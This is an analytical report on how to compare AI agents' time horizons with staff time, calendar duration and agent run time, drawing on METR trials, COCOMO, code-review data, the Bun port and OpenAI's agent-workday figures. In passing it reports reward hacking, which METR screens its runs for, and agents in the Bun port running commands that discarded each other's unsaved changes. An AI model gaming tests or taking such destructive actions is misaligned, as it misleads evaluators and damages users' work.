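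The reply's figures imply that a newcomer spends one to five months learning enough for a month-long task. Onboarding time therefore isn't fixed either, since a larger job usually involves more of the project. If it were exactly proportional to the job's length, the onboarding model would become the multiplier model again. For multi-day work, the true gap probably lies between the two columns of the table, but nobody in the exchange had timings to narrow it down. The first writer wanted measurements of people with high and low context on more kinds of problems and a wider range of task lengths.

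The choice between a multiplier and a fixed onboarding time also affects how fast AI seems to improve. Suppose the baseline horizon on project work rises from 10 to 40 hours. If we divide by a multiplier of 10, the equivalent staff time rises from 1 hour to 4. If we instead subtract 9 hours of onboarding, it rises from 1 hour to 31. With the onboarding adjustment, progress would look much faster in staff time than on METR's chart, at least until onboarding became a small part of the task.

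If a project task would take a contractor 16 hours, dividing by a multiplier of 5 to 18 gives a staff time of 3.2 to 0.9 hours. Subtracting 9 hours of onboarding time instead gives 7 hours, and subtracting the 80 minutes that fit METR's issues gives 14.7 hours. Anyone who quotes a single staff time for a 16-hour task should say which of these assumptions they used.

The conversion makes sense only for work on an existing project. METR designed most of its benchmark tasks to need little context, and a self-contained task has no maintainer who could do it ten times faster. Dividing a model's published 12-hour horizon by 10 to get "1.2 hours for an employee" applies a speed difference found on existing projects to tasks that mostly don't require knowing a project.

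tuesdaybornwhale, in *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, argues that METR should replace these tasks with ones that need as much context as ordinary software jobs, and time people who already have it. Most software development is of that kind, so staff time would be a better guide to which jobs AI could automate. But the agents' results on METR's issues were more consistent with the contractors' times than with the maintainers'. Staff time may therefore be the better measure of what an agent's success is worth to a company, while baseline time is better for predicting whether the agent will succeed.

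### Albanie's argument that agents will get the context

Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher, argued soon after the 2025 paper that context would make time horizons grow faster than METR's trend. He used a rough figure of tenfold for the advantage of knowing a project, and attributed most of it to what the maintainers had learned long before.

Agents can take in text far faster than people, but METR's agents had no access to much of what new employees read and hear, such as chat threads, emails, plans and records of meetings. Albanie called this unused information a "context overhang". Because it is so valuable, he expected companies to overcome the obstacles to sharing it, mainly awkward formats and security risks. Agents would then gain at least most of what people gain from onboarding. Many long, valuable tasks depend heavily on context, so he predicted a sharp rise in horizons, followed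 by smoother growth once agents had used the most informative material.

In the tenfold case, an agent with a 10-hour horizon can do jobs that take a maintainer about one hour. If Albanie is right, the same agent with full context could do jobs that take the maintainer close to 10 hours.

Albanie's prediction depends on which tasks the horizon covers. Extra context can't help much on tasks that METR designed to need little of it, and he accepted that his argument fails if the chart is only meant to forecast such tasks. His argument applies if the suite has to include more context-heavy work as the tasks get longer to remain representative of real jobs.

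The argument also assumes that the useful context exists in a form that an agent can read. Developers have since begun to write such material for agents, in files with names such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md that record a project's structure and conventions. *Agent READMEs* (2025) examines how developers write and maintain these files but does not measure how much they help.

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to add refunds to a program. The agent records the time of each refund in the server's local time zone because that is the most common pattern in its training data, but the team had decided otherwise and noted the decision only in its wiki. The paper recommends moving the decision into a specification that the agent loads at the start of every session.

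Without such a record, an agent has to learn the project from scratch in every session, like each of the 40 new contractors in the example above, and reviewers have to catch the same mistakes repeatedly. A written specification replaces this repeated work with a one-time effort, so better records could move agents from the multiplier model towards the onboarding model. The paper argues for this in principle, and the refund example doesn't show how many hours a team would save.

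### The 2025 trial with experienced developers

Developers who already know a project have less to gain from an AI that helps them understand it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR with 16 such developers. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years and contributed 1,500 changes. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

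The developers listed real issues that they wanted to fix and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI tools on each issue. METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 246 issues, which took two hours on average. They reported their own working time, including any revisions after another developer reviewed the change. When they used AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

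Issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Staff can therefore be wrong even about whether an AI saved them time. The developers were much better at judging how long issues would take relative to each other. The correlation between their forecast and actual times was about 0.6.

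Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, two of which concern context. AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew well and on those they could do without looking things up. One developer said there was "no way agent mode can do better than me" on a specialised part of the code that he maintained. Another used AI for his first attempt at Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) and estimated that it saved him three hours. The onboarding model would predict this pattern, since an AI that mainly shortens learning saves an expert little time. Becker and colleagues caution that these comparisons divide a small sample into smaller groups.

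The other explanation was developers' unwritten knowledge of the project. One developer said that a certain line had to stay for compatibility with older versions in an odd case, but that the model lacked this information and it was very hard to explain to it. This is a problem for Albanie's argument, because a company can't give an agent context that nobody has written down.

The trial tested experts working on mature code with AI tools from February to June 2025. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that the results didn't show AI slowed most developers, and that later models might well speed up the same people.

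### Agents alone on the same kind of issue

In August 2025 METR published a follow-up in which an agent worked on such issues by itself. METR chose 18 issues from two of the trial's repositories. The issues had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got a working copy of the code as it stood before the human fix. METR then ran the tests the human developer had written for that fix, which the agent had not seen. It excluded attempts in which the agent had found the human solution online.

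The agent passed the tests in 38% of attempts, with a 95% interval from 19% to 57%. METR then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 issues and found none that the project could have accepted as it was. Even the four that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them had missing or poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair those four, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the issues. These repair times are rough guesses, and the projects' maintainers didn't make them.

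The two scores have opposite implications for the gap between staff time and baseline time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. If its success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's does, it should pass about 45% of tasks with a baseline time of 1.3 hours, the time the maintainers took. If the baseline time were 5 to 18 times longer, or 6.5 to 23 hours, it should pass only 18% to 7%. Its score of 38% on automatic tests is closer to 45%, which suggests hardly any gap. METR concluded that the core of these issues was no harder for the agent than benchmark tasks that take people about an hour.

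The large gap fits the results under full review better. An agent with a 45% chance of resolving each issue would fail 15 in a row about once in 8,000 times, while one with a 7% to 18% chance would do so 5% to 34% of the time.

The scores differ because the maintainers' 1.3 hours also covered documentation, tests and tidy code, while the automatic tests checked only whether the new feature worked. Comparing staff time with an automatic pass rate therefore means comparing the time for a whole job with success at part of it. The agent is also unlikely to have failed for lack of access to information, because the projects discuss their work in public and METR judged that none of the issues required private knowledge. Access to a project's conventions was evidently not enough for the agent to follow them.

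A larger test that METR published in March 2026 had a similar result. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three well-known projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions to SWE-bench tasks. METR (2026) found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the contributions that passed the automatic tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike a human contributor, had no chance to respond to the reviewer's comments, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

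### The 2026 update to the trial

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026 and warned that they were unreliable.

| Group | Change in working time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
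| New developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Negative figures mean the work took less time. Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than these estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and the pay had fallen to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

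TFD's reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help substantially. This supports METR's concern about the missing tasks, but it can't show how much time AI would have saved on them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), more recent models seem to speed developers up materially, but this type of trial can no longer measure by how much.

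The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. Becker and colleagues had said that AI might help more on such projects, but the estimated saving was smaller for the new group. The intervals overlap too much for this difference to be evidence against the onboarding model.

Later estimates of the effect on staff time are higher but depend on more assumptions. In July, Kwa (2026) inferred from Anthropic's records of merged code that coding agents had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. He presented this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagreed with it.

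Staff time has become harder to record. Some developers in the second trial worked on something else while an agent ran, and couldn't say how long each task had taken them. If a maintainer spends two hours supervising agents on three issues, any split of those hours among the issues is partly arbitrary.

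## How to relate hours of work to the calendar length of a project

An article in the newsletter Understanding AI equates a "week-long" task with 40 hours of human labour. But a 40-hour task seldom takes one calendar week, because people rarely spend the whole working day on one task and most work has to wait for somebody else at some point. A simple relation connects the two:

calendar duration = labour hours ÷ (people × focused hours per day) + waiting

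Duration and waiting are in working days. Focused hours are the hours per day each person can spend on this task, and waiting counts only days when nobody works on it. One person with 4 focused hours a day needs 10 working days for a 40-hour task. If work also stops for 5 days while the person waits for an answer or approval, the task takes 15 working days, or three calendar weeks.

### Focused hours in a working day

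*Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities over their last five workdays. Coding took about 11% of the week, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing other people's code 5%. Communication and meetings took 12%, more than any other activity.

Coding takes up 11% of a 40-hour week, or less than an hour a day. That is too low for converting a baseline time, which also includes debugging and design. The three together take up 26%, or about two hours a day, so a 40-hour task would take about 19 working days. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the survey listed writing tests and tidying old code separately.

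In another survey, *Understanding coordination in global software engineering* (2020), developers at one company reported a very different workday, with 5.4 hours of programming and 1.6 hours of testing. At seven hours a day, the same task would take less than six working days. They also reported about two hours of meetings, which makes a nine-hour day before email or breaks, so they may have overestimated or counted some hours twice.

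*Knowledge Activation* (2026) compares such studies and attributes the spread mainly to how researchers ask the question. Surveys with detailed lists of activities put coding at 11–16% of the week, but the 11% is Kumar and colleagues' own result, so it isn't independent confirmation. Only 8% of the developers they invited completed their survey, which ran during a security drive at Microsoft.

The examples here assume 4 hours a day, which is between these extremes. A team converting its own work should instead record its hours for a few weeks and use that figure. Someone working on two projects has to split their focused hours between them.

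### Work that people cannot divide

Taken literally, the relation implies that ten people finish a job in a tenth of the time, which Fred Brooks disputed in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book of essays he finished in 1974 after managing a large software project at IBM. A man-month, or person-month, is one person's work for one month. Brooks accepted that multiplying the number of people by the number of months gives a project's cost, but denied that it measures the project's progress.

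Brooks wrote that people and months are interchangeable only if workers can divide the job without having to communicate, as they can when reaping wheat. If each step depends on the one before, extra people don't shorten the job, and Brooks thought much debugging was like this. Most software projects fall in between. A team can share the work, but it has to train each new member, and each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of people in a team of n may need to coordinate their parts.

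The table adds training and coordination time to the 40-hour task but leaves out waiting time. It assumes that the work divides evenly, each additional person needs 9 hours of training, each pair spends 2 hours coordinating, and everyone has 4 focused hours a day.

| People | Total labour | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 hours | 10.0 |
| 2 | 51 hours | 6.4 |
| 3 | 64 hours | 5.3 |
| 5 | 96 hours | 4.8 |
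| 10 | 211 hours | 5.3 |

With these invented costs, ten people take as long as three and use more than three times the labour.

In an example from Brooks, three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work, but the first month's work takes them two months. Nine person-months of work remain, with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them. Only two people make progress that month, which leaves five people with seven person-months of work for the fourth month.

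On these figures the job would finish after about 4.4 months, compared with 5 if the manager had added nobody. Brooks thought the team would lose even this gain, because it would have to divide the work again, discard some of what it had done and test for longer. He summed this up as "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which he admitted was an outrageous oversimplification.

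### The COCOMO schedule equation

Brooks argued from experience and had few measurements. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) provides equations that the centre fitted to data from 161 software projects. For a project with average conditions, the labour in person-months (PM) depends on the size of the program in thousands of lines of code:

PM = 2.94 × size^E

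The exponent E is above 1 if labour grows faster than size. The schedule equation then gives the calendar duration in months:

duration = 3.67 × PM^F, where F = 0.28 + 0.2 × (E − 0.91)

The manual works through a program of 100,000 lines with E = 1.15:

- Labour is 2.94 × 100^1.15 = 586.6 person-months.
- F is 0.28 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.328.
- Duration is 3.67 × 586.6^0.328 = 29.7 months.
- Average staff is 586.6 ÷ 29.7, or about 20 people.

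With an exponent of roughly one third, a project with eight times the labour takes only about twice as long, because about four times as many people work on it. If the labour in the manual's example fell by 80%, to 117 person-months, the equation would give a duration of 17.5 months, only 41% shorter, because the team would also shrink from 20 people to about 7.

This is only a rough guide to how AI agents would change a schedule. The equation compares large projects with small ones, all from before 2001. A large project would still need a large project's decisions and approvals even if agents did most of the labour, so it could take longer than 17.5 months. A company could also keep all 20 people and try to finish sooner. Even for ordinary projects, the manual recommends refitting at least the constants 2.94 and 3.67 to an organisation's own records.

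### What an agent can shorten

For a small project, the simple relation is easier to use. If an agent removes 80% of the labour from the 15-day project but none of the waiting, the person has 8 hours of work left instead of 40, which takes 2 working days at 4 focused hours a day. With the 5 days of waiting, the project takes 7 working days, so cutting the labour by 80% shortens the project by 53%.

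The result depends on how the original 15 days divide between work and waiting. All three projects in the next table take 40 labour hours and 15 working days without an agent.

| Focused hours per day | Days of work | Days of waiting | Duration with the agent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 15 | 0 | 3 days | 80% |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 7 days | 53% |
| 8 | 5 | 10 | 11 days | 27% |

Even an agent that did all the labour could not shorten the last project below 10 days. The calculation also assumes that the agent runs while the person is busy with other things. If the person has to wait for the agent, its run time adds to the duration.

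The remaining 8 hours go into instructing the agent, checking its output and correcting it. This time may not fall in proportion to the model's improvement. According to a note by a main author on METR's 2025 paper, an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more human labour.

How much an agent shortens a project also depends on which parts of the work it can do. Brooks planned his software projects as one-third planning, one-sixth coding and one-half testing. If an agent did all the coding instantly but none of the other work, a project on that plan would be only one-sixth shorter.

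METR's own evaluations take longer on the calendar than the agents' run time would suggest. To measure a model's time horizon, METR launches about 1,000 agent runs. The runs are independent, so in theory they should all finish in about a day, but the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

METR first has to arrange access to the model and try it on a small set of practice tasks, to choose a scaffold and fix avoidable failures. Once the runs start, the software that runs the tasks often breaks, or a task turns out to need repair, and METR has to restart runs. It then searches the results for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Several people check the suspicious runs and settle their scores before METR does the final analysis. If the agents finished instantly, METR would save about one day out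 of 7 to 14. METR says it is working on making the process faster, but most of the time savings will have to come from the other steps.

### Review as the limiting step

In software companies, much of the waiting happens at review. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year.

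The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The number of developers also grew, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review as before.

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-created took about 22% longer from first commit to final decision than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, after adjustment for size. Most of the delay came after a human began reviewing. He and colleagues caution that the AI-labelled changes may have been more complex in ways they couldn't measure.

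Developers can start another change while one is waiting, so their output can double even if each change takes longer to finish. Projects therefore don't necessarily finish in half the time when developers produce twice as much with AI.

The same data allow a rough comparison of labour with calendar time. In April 2026 developers submitted about 2.5 pull requests per active day, so assuming an eight-hour day, each took its author at most about 3.2 hours on average. Among changes that a human reviewed with written comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 73 elapsed hours in 2026, over 20 times as long. The typical gap is smaller, because this compares an average with the slowest tenth, and those slow changes probably took more labour too.

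If AI-written changes in the 15-day project met a similar delay, the project would save less time. Suppose all 5 days of waiting are for review and grow by 20%, the increase He and colleagues found in the time between the first human review and the decision. The project would then take 8 working days instead of 7.

A company can also cut the waiting by reviewing less. At the company in the study, the time within which 90% of merged changes were finished rose to about 66 hours during 2025, then fell because more changes bypassed careful human review, not because reviewers worked faster. The share of pull requests with written human comments dropped from about 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but He and colleagues had no records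 of defects or outages.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where human reviewers of public AI research projects wrote fewer comments per thousand changed lines than before. The decline appeared in both AI-written and other code. This is only indirect evidence of less careful review, because fewer comments could also mean cleaner code.

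*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a July and August 2026 survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, in which the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing code. Kumar and colleagues found in 2024 that reviewing took 5% of the week, or about 2 hours. But Newman and colleagues recruited people who had recently commented on code, so the difference doesn't show how much reviewing has grown.

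In the survey, developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. Overloaded developers may be the most likely to turn to AI, which could hide a real benefit. Of the respondents, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. Interviewees explained that developers now often build a design with AI before discussing it with anyone. Disagreements that colleagues might once have settled before coding began then come up at review, when a new design means redoing the work.

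Evidence that covers more companies is weaker. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 report by Faros AI, a software vendor, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and their review time was 91% longer.

Policy partly determines how much waiting remains when a project uses an agent. Newman and colleagues cite the software company StrongDM, which forbids human review of its agents' code, and the Debian project, whose guidelines require human review of every change. With the same agent and labour hours, a project under StrongDM's rule could finish much sooner than one under Debian's, though with less assurance about the result.

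### What a three-year task could mean

Longer human work usually involves more people. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, but the author's note for METR says that most months-long human tasks require collaboration. So it is unclear what "a three-year task" would mean if time horizons became that long.

A task length of three years could mean three years of one person's labour, which is 36 person-months, or about 6,000 hours at 167 hours a month. It could also mean a project that lasts three calendar years. The COCOMO equation, with the exponent from the manual's example, shows how much the two differ.

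| Meaning of "three-year task" | Labour | Calendar duration | Average staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years of labour | 36 person-months | 12 months | 3 |
| Three years on the calendar | 1,055 person-months | 36 months | 29 |

The calendar reading involves about 29 times as much labour. Neither project fits METR's definition of a task very well, because a team would divide either one into parts and METR counts only work that can't be trivially split. Work that one person does alone for three years, such as writing a difficult book, comes closer, though authors usually have help from an editor.

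A project's calendar length also depends on how much feedback the AI gets from people. Suppose the AI takes on the 6,000 hours of labour and needs a manager's decision once for every 40 hours of work, as a human employee might. If it waits one working day for each of the 150 decisions, the project takes at least 150 working days, or about seven months, however fast the AI works. An AI that needed no decisions could deliver the result as soon as its run ended.

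## How to measure how long an agent runs

Even when a statement is clearly about run time, the hours can refer to different things. "The agent worked for 30 hours" can mean the elapsed time of one run, the time the agent spent computing, the longest stretch it worked without an intervention, or the combined hours of several agents.

In an invented example, a developer starts an agent at 9 am on Monday and corrects it at 1 pm. At 7 pm the agent stops to ask a question. She answers at 8 am on Tuesday, and the agent finishes at 3 pm. For 6 of the agent's working hours, four subagents (agents it starts to handle parts of the job) run alongside it.

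| Reading | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time of the run | 9 am Monday to 3 pm Tuesday | 30 hours |
| Computing time | 30 hours minus 13 hours of waiting for an answer | 17 hours |
| Longest stretch of work without an intervention | 8 am to 3 pm on Tuesday | 7 hours |
| Agent-hours, summed over all agents | 17 + 4 × 6 | 41 hours |

Elapsed time measures how long the developer waits for a result, so it is the figure to use for project planning. Computing time depends on the speed of the model and its tools, and helps explain what the run cost. Agent-hours measure how much agent capacity the developer used, and a total far above the elapsed time shows that agents worked in parallel.

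The longest stretch without an intervention comes closest to what people mean by working autonomously. But it shows only that nobody stepped in, perhaps because the work was going well or because the developer was asleep. If the overnight wait counted as work, the longest stretch would be 19 hours, from 1 pm on Monday to 8 am on Tuesday.

### Why a longer run can mean a worse agent

METR doesn't publish run times because they vary too much, but it says agents are usually faster than people on the tasks they complete, mainly because they take fewer actions. An agent can often write a program in one go where a person would write, test and rewrite it, and it has to look up fewer things. Many agents also write code much faster than people do. This comparison excludes failed runs, which can continue until they reach METR's limits on time and on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and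 writes.

The same model can also run at different speeds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mentions a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as fast as the normal mode. Suppose a task has a baseline time of 16 hours, and an agent must write 900,000 tokens and run one hour of tests to finish it.

| Agent | Writing | Tests | Repeating a failed fix | Run time |
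|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed, 50 tokens per second | 5 hours | 1 hour | none | 6 hours |
| Fast mode, 125 tokens per second | 2 hours | 1 hour | none | 3 hours |
| Better model at normal speed, needing half the tokens | 2.5 hours | 1 hour | none | 3.5 hours |
| Normal speed, stuck in a loop for a day | 5 hours | 1 hour | 24 hours | 30 hours |

All four agents do the same 16-hour task, and the one with the longest run time wasted 80% of it. Users run into this problem in practice. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 times people interrupted Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In 17% of them, people interrupted because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

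### Divisible and serial work

An agent can also run for a long time because it has many short jobs to do. METR doesn't count such a series, like a thousand one-hour maths problems, as a long task. It also doesn't count a search for particular facts in a ten-million-word text, since many people or agents could each search part of it.

An agent that needs 6 minutes per problem takes 100 hours, or more than four days, to solve a thousand problems. Fifty agents working in parallel would finish in 2 hours. Both runs use 100 agent-hours, and the longer one is no better evidence of ability.

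METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Extra agents help much less with such serial work. Suppose a job consists of translating 1,000 files, at 6 minutes each, followed by 10 hours of serial debugging:

elapsed time = serial hours + divisible hours ÷ number of agents

Suppose a project involves 100 hours of work that can be divided evenly among agents, followed by ten hours of debugging that must be done in sequence. One agent would take 110 hours to finish, fifty would take 12, and a thousand would take 10.1. The ten hours of debugging are a better test of whether an agent can handle long tasks than the other hundred.

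### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the 30-hour run

In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* (September 2025), Anthropic said it had observed its new model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". This claim about run time was widely reported.

The Axios article *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* (2025) compared the 30 hours with seven hours for Claude Opus 4. Fortune (2025), citing Anthropic, reported that the model had built an entire software application in that time with "minimal oversight".

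The 30 hours are most likely the elapsed time of a run. Because there was some oversight, though minimal, the longest stretch without an intervention may have been shorter. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of interventions, the computing time or the number of agents. It also doesn't identify the tasks, so a reader can't estimate how long a person would have needed. "Observed" means only that it happened at least once, and the announcement doesn't report how often such runs failed.

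Going from 7 to 30 hours in the four months between the two models would be a doubling about every two months, faster than any rate METR has published, but it would measure progress only if both models had done comparable work at comparable speed. METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a later Anthropic model, at nearly five hours. This is consistent with the 30-hour claim because an agent with a five-hour horizon can spend 30 hours on a series of easier jobs, or on a hard one that it fails.

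### How long Claude Code works between human turns

Anthropic's 2026 study measured how long turns last in ordinary use of Claude Code. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

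A 30-hour turn would be 40 times as long as that. Sonnet 4.5's long run was therefore extremely unusual, made up of several turns, or done outside the interactive sessions that Anthropic studied. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes normal agent use as independent work "for minutes or hours".

Turn length is the elapsed time between stops, so it roughly measures how long an agent runs without intervention. But Anthropic gives percentiles of all turns, not the longest stretch in a typical job. Its own staff intervened 3.3 times per session on average in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, so one job could easily take several turns. The turn figures also don't separate computing from waiting or add up subagents' hours. A long turn isn't necessarily unsupervised, because users may approve individual actions during it. Even experienced users let Claude act without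 any manual approval in fewer than half of their sessions.

Anthropic attributes the growth in the longest turns only partly to better models. The increase was smooth across releases, whereas better models alone should have caused a jump at each release. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter again. The number of users was growing fast by then, and Anthropic suspects that people had also returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work tasks. Neither the growth in users nor the shift in tasks would affect a model's time horizon.

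Turns can get shorter because users supervise better. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users approve fewer actions in advance, but watch the work and step in when it goes wrong.

### The port of Bun

In May 2026, Claude agents translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner, who created Bun, reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he ran about 50 workflows continuously over 11 days. Each workflow was a loop that gave agents tasks, had other agents review the results and applied the corrections. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5, so this isn't an independent test.

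Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, he started the agents on all 1,448. Within about two minutes they were disrupting one another's work, because several used commands that set aside or discard unsaved changes in a shared copy of the code. He had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid those commands, then split the work among 64 agents, 16 in each of four copies of the code. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two looked for mistakes and another made corrections.

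According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days. If all 64 agents worked the whole time, they would have spent 3,072 agent-hours, or 2.1 per file. Four agents handled each file, so each would have spent about half an hour on it. The translation was therefore mostly a very large number of short jobs. None of the new code worked yet. The agents spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors (faults that stop a program from being built). They then worked on getting Bun's commands to run and its tests to pass, which is harder to divide.

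The 11 days, or 264 hours, are the elapsed time of the whole project, not the length of a single run. If the 50 workflows had run one after another without a gap, they would have averaged about five hours each. The total agent-hours can't be calculated from the 11 days either. If 64 agents had run throughout, the total would have been about 16,900 agent-hours, but activity was uneven. The agents saved 695 sets of changes in the busiest hour and none between 8 and 11 am on 7 May, though they may have been working then without saving anything.

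Sumner also intervened during the 11 days. For most of that time, he monitored the workflows, read their output and had Claude change the loops when he found a problem. One engineer supervising dozens of agents is remarkable, but it doesn't show that an agent can work alone for 11 days.

Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a full year to do the port by hand. For three people, that would be about 6,000 labour hours. Under METR's rule, this isn't a 6,000-hour task, because so much of it can be divided by file. The agents also had a complete working version to copy and a test suite with a million checks that didn't depend on the programming language, and most projects have neither.

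The ported code did go into use. On 19 July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, which runs on Bun. That was 76 days after the port began, so the port took between 11 and 76 calendar days, depending on what counts as acceptance.

### OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays of effort" for every workday of human labour. The company calculated agent-workdays by adding up the run time of all its researchers' agents and dividing the total by eight hours.

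Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. Four agents running for 6.2 hours each would reach that total, as would 25 agents running for about an hour each. A single agent running for 24 hours would come close, at three agent-workdays. The figure doesn't include the length of any one run, the time agents spent waiting or the longest stretch without an intervention.

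It also doesn't measure how much human labour the agents replaced. Suppose an agent spends eight hours watching a training run that a person would check for five minutes every hour. That counts as a full agent-workday but replaces 40 minutes of labour. If another agent takes one hour to write code that would take a person eight, that counts as an eighth of an agent-workday but replaces a full day of labour. This matters for the OpenAI figure because monitoring was one of the uses that grew notably between January and August.

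A faster model would lower the figure. If OpenAI's agents did the same work 2.5 times as fast, the 3.1 agent-workdays would become 1.24, even though the researchers would get their results sooner.

The agents' run time doesn't measure how much research they produced. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing capacity had also grown significantly. The company expects overall progress to be slower than such figures suggest, because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck. More than half of the successful tasks rated as taking a human four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

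The term "agent-workday" is easy to misread. The headline of the Polish news report *Wyrabia trzy dniówki w osiem godzin. Oto nowy zautomatyzowany stażysta OpenAI* (Spider's Web, 2026) says that OpenAI's automated intern does three days' work in eight hours, although the article describes the ratio correctly. OpenAI repeated the phrase "agent-workdays of effort" in a business essay the same month, again next to "human labor".

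The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays is also an average over the whole organisation. In mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 of agent output a day at list prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. A minority of heavy users may therefore account for most of the total.

OpenAI's November update gave a higher figure. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agent use had risen from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. That is 45.6 agent-hours, and a single agent can run for at most 24 hours in a day. By mid-October, over two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16. Sixteen agents running at once would reach that total in less than three hours.

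### METR's analysis of its own transcripts

To find out how much labour agents save, someone has to estimate how long people would have taken without them. In an analysis for METR (2026), Amy Deng tried this with 5,305 transcripts (records of Claude Code sessions) from seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. She calculated a ratio for each person and day:

time savings factor = estimated human time without AI ÷ human time spent with AI

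Neither the time without AI nor the time with AI is agent run time. For the time without AI, one language model summarised each transcript, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful output. The estimate leaves out failed work, abandoned work and the effort of setting up agents. For the time with AI, Deng counted the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. A period counted once even if the person was using several sessions, and an agent running unattended overnight added nothing.

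The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The table shows four of the seven people. Its last column is the hours multiplied by the factor, so these values are approximate.

| Person | Hours using Claude Code per active day | Average number of agents running | Time savings factor | Estimated human work per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.3 | 2.7 | 11.6 | 130 hours |
| B | 4.1 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 26 hours |
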